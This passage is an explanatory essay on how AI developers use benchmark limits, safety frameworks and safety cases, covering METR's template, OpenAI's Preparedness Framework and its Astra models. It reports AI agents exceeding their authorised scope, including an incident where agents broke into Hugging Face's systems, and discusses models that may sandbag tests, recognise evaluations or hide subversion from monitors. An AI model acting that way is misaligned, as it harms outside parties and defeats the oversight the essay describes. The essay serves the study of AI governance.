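| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 57.4% | 73.1% | 79% |
| BioLP-Bench (laboratory procedures) | 20% | 33% | 38.4% |

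Under this rule, every check must pass, so a single score at or above its limit ends the exemption. The result is closer to a hold than a block, because the company then has to start more intensive testing and adopt any protections that prove necessary. A false alarm therefore leads to some extra study, so it is reasonable to set the limits low.

The rule is easy to apply because it uses existing tests, most of which a program can score. Outsiders can check it too, since the company publishes its scores with each release and anyone with access to the model can rerun the public tests. They would still need to know how hard the company tried to score well. Developers normally want high scores, but under this rule a low score spares them work, and a badly written prompt or agent program can produce one. For tests of agents, METR asks developers to try several agent programs and to read the transcripts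 for simple failures.

The limits also become outdated quickly. OpenAI's o1 models came out in the same year as GPT-4o and scored 13 to 16 points higher on the two laboratory tests. Once nearly every new model exceeds the limits, the rule no longer separates risky models from harmless ones. A company can't simply raise the limits to match the newest models. Scoring below the models of early 2024 is reassuring because those models did not cause a catastrophe, and the company would first need to know that the newer models were harmless too.

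After a model crosses a limit, METR's template relies much more on judgement. The company looks for tasks that a dangerous capability would require but the model can't do, even after a serious effort to make it succeed, including extra training. A company committee and an outside organisation then decide which capabilities they can rule out. If they can't rule one out, the company must put the matching protections in place or halt development and deployment until it has. The company bears the burden of proof, as in a non-inferiority test. It repeats the process at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model using four times the effective computing power used for the last one it examined.

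### How OpenAI's framework uses scores

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework does not cover a fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy.

Each capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI defines these thresholds in words. For example, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. No benchmark measures that directly, so OpenAI runs automated tests as stand-ins and sets "indicative thresholds" for them in advance.

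| Stage | Evidence | Who acts | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Automated tests, then deeper studies if needed | Safety Advisory Group | Threshold reached, not reached, or more study |
| Safeguards | A report on the protections and the remaining risk | Safety Advisory Group | Recommend release, more testing or different conditions |
| Release | The group's recommendation | Chief executive or a person they designate | Approve or reject |
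| Oversight | Reports from management | Board of directors and its safety committee | May reverse the decision |

The deeper studies can include experts trying to misuse the model or laboratory trials run by outside organisations. Even when a score is above an indicative threshold, the group weighs all the available evidence, including how sound the tests are, before it decides. If the score is below the threshold, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability or ask for more study. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

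The Safety Advisory Group can't stop a release. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and may decide without the group. The automated tests are not a gate by the definition used for the shop, because a bad result stops a release only if the leadership acts on it or the board steps in.

The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the framework's High threshold for cybersecurity vague and says it is very unclear how much assurance about safeguards against misuse would be enough. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI, which wants to release the model, decides what is sufficient.

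Other developers also send some test results to people for review. *All the lab's AI safety plans* compares the policies of 2025. When a Google DeepMind model reaches an alert threshold, the company's safety councils or similar bodies review and approve a response plan. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sent high-risk cases to the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. It also called for an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level.

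### When OpenAI couldn't rule out a threshold

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply the Critical threshold to Astra, an unreleased model. Internal tests over a few days showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability, based on these results and experts' assessments.

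The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Its rules for a model that might be Critical were less definite. If OpenAI forecast that a model would reach that level, the framework called for extreme caution and extra safeguards, but it left further studies to the advisory group's discretion.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by August 18 the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. Many Astra jobs were waiting for more secure computer systems, while some that already met the new requirements continued. The slowdown was also a response to a July incident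 in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so it doesn't show what OpenAI would have done in response to the Astra results alone.

OpenAI also began to monitor all use of Astra with tools. If an automated monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a firmer rule for uncertainty about an alert than the framework had for uncertainty about a model.

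On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* calls it the first model the company has placed at that level. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations. In November, the company released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claims that the model found 81 serious unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and helped build working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Such results match the threshold's wording much more closely than a benchmark score does.

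A Critical rating therefore changed the conditions of release without preventing it. This is consistent with the framework, which allows a dangerous model to go to trusted users if the safeguards are good enough. But the halt applied only until OpenAI specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides which safeguards are adequate. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the framework on August 18, eleven days after it first said that Astra might have reached that level.

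### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. In late September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, names GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that OpenAI held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive or a person they designate makes such decisions.

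The fault concerned what the model tends to do, but the High and Critical thresholds cover what it can do. The framework does list evidence that a model follows instructions, such as large-scale use or realistic tests in which it "consistently" does what users want. But it sets no rate for "consistently", and a suitable one would be hard to choose. If an agent exceeded its authority in one task out of 10,000 and users gave it a million tasks a day, it would do so 100 times a day. That might be tolerable if it edited an extra file each time, but not if it broke into another company's server.

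OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 even though it went beyond users' requests in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI may have decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because its violations were more frequent or more serious, or because the standard had changed. OpenAI says it strengthened its alignment requirements after the Hugging Face incident. Outsiders could tell these explanations apart if OpenAI set a numerical limit in advance.

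### Fixed limits and commercial pressure

The best argument for fixed limits is that a company sets them before it knows which product they will delay. When a launch is close, staff can find reasons, some of them good, to distrust almost any bad result. At the first stage of METR's template, if a model reaches one limit, the stricter measures apply even if everyone thinks the test is misleading. In OpenAI's framework, by contrast, a deeper study can overturn a worrying score.

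A fixed limit gives little protection if the company can easily change it. METR's template requires a committee to approve any change at least two weeks before it takes effect, and requires the company to publish the change in a log with links to earlier versions. A company could still loosen its rules, but outsiders would see when it did and could ask why.

Judgement handles bad or outdated tests better than a fixed score threshold does. If OpenAI had relied on SWE-bench Verified to measure coding ability, the faulty tasks would have made its models look less capable than they were. In the Astra case, people also acted on incomplete evidence within days of the first results. But discretion doesn't guarantee caution, as the GPT-4o release showed. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleges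 an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development above safety, and cites 80 incidents as signs of lost control. No court has ruled on those claims.

Competition can weaken both kinds of rule. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Even then, one developer's carelessness could lead another to lower its standards.

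Shared limits would reduce that pressure, and OpenAI's leaders proposed some on about December 1, 2026. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, describes the plan. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI wants to base the levels on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

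perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

Perplexity is harder to saturate than an exam, but it is difficult to compare between companies. Suppose two models each give a word a 1% chance. One treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity on that word is 100. The other splits the word into two tokens and gives each a 10% chance, so its perplexity is 10, although the predictions are equally good. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published values come from its internal code and that outsiders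 can't verify them. As it stands, the measure lacks the main advantage of METR's benchmark limits. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the levels.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that makes it hard to build arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

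A list of passed checks leaves out the reasons to think they are enough. Suppose the shop wants to show that its agent will lose no more than $2,000 a month to wrongful refunds. With 1,000 improper claims a month at $50 each, the agent may pay at most 4% of them. The shop's conclusion then depends on four conditions: the agent's failure rate is at most 4%, the test cases resemble real claims, the graders are right, and customers don't start making more improper claims once the agent is in use.

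A candidate that passes all 30 refusal cases could still have a failure rate as high as 9.5%, which would cost about $4,750 a month. The argument therefore fails at its first step. By writing the argument out, the shop learns that it needs at least 74 clean runs. The other steps need their own evidence. If the argument rests on four independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is 81%.

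METR's template mentions three grounds for a frontier model's safety case. The model may be unable to do the harm (inability), other safeguards may stop it even if it tries (control), or there may be good evidence that it won't try (alignment). Benchmark scores are mainly evidence about inability. As models become more capable, developers have to rely more on control and alignment, which are harder to measure.

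Anthropic published sketches of safety case arguments in 2024 and explained that a full case could run to hundreds of pages. It thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably infeasible, and suggests that a case should ideally establish an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. A long document can hide a weak step from busy reviewers, and the people who write it usually want the project to go ahead.

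OpenAI's guidelines try to counter this by giving several people a veto. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, senior managers including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist should review the safety case, and each should be able to block the training run. That is stricter than the 2025 framework, in which the advisory group can only recommend. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one would spot it 87.5% of the time. In practice they all read the same document, so a flaw well hidden from one is probably hidden from the others too.

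Scores still have a role in a safety case. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that say developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested and set specific thresholds for blocking. A fixed limit makes sense there because much of the other evidence in the case is weaker if the model recognises tests. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later decision to release a model. By November, however, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before public release.

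Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, is due to examine an argument of this type inside OpenAI over four months. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. The second and third claims rely on the fourth, because if a model could plan subversion without showing it in its reasoning, finding no attempts would be weak evidence that it had made none. A checklist could record all four claims as passed without showing this dependence.

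Apollo is one of four outside organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce, another of the four organisations, may partly address this gap in early 2027, when it and OpenAI intend to conduct a follow-up study that includes information on how test results affect release decisions.
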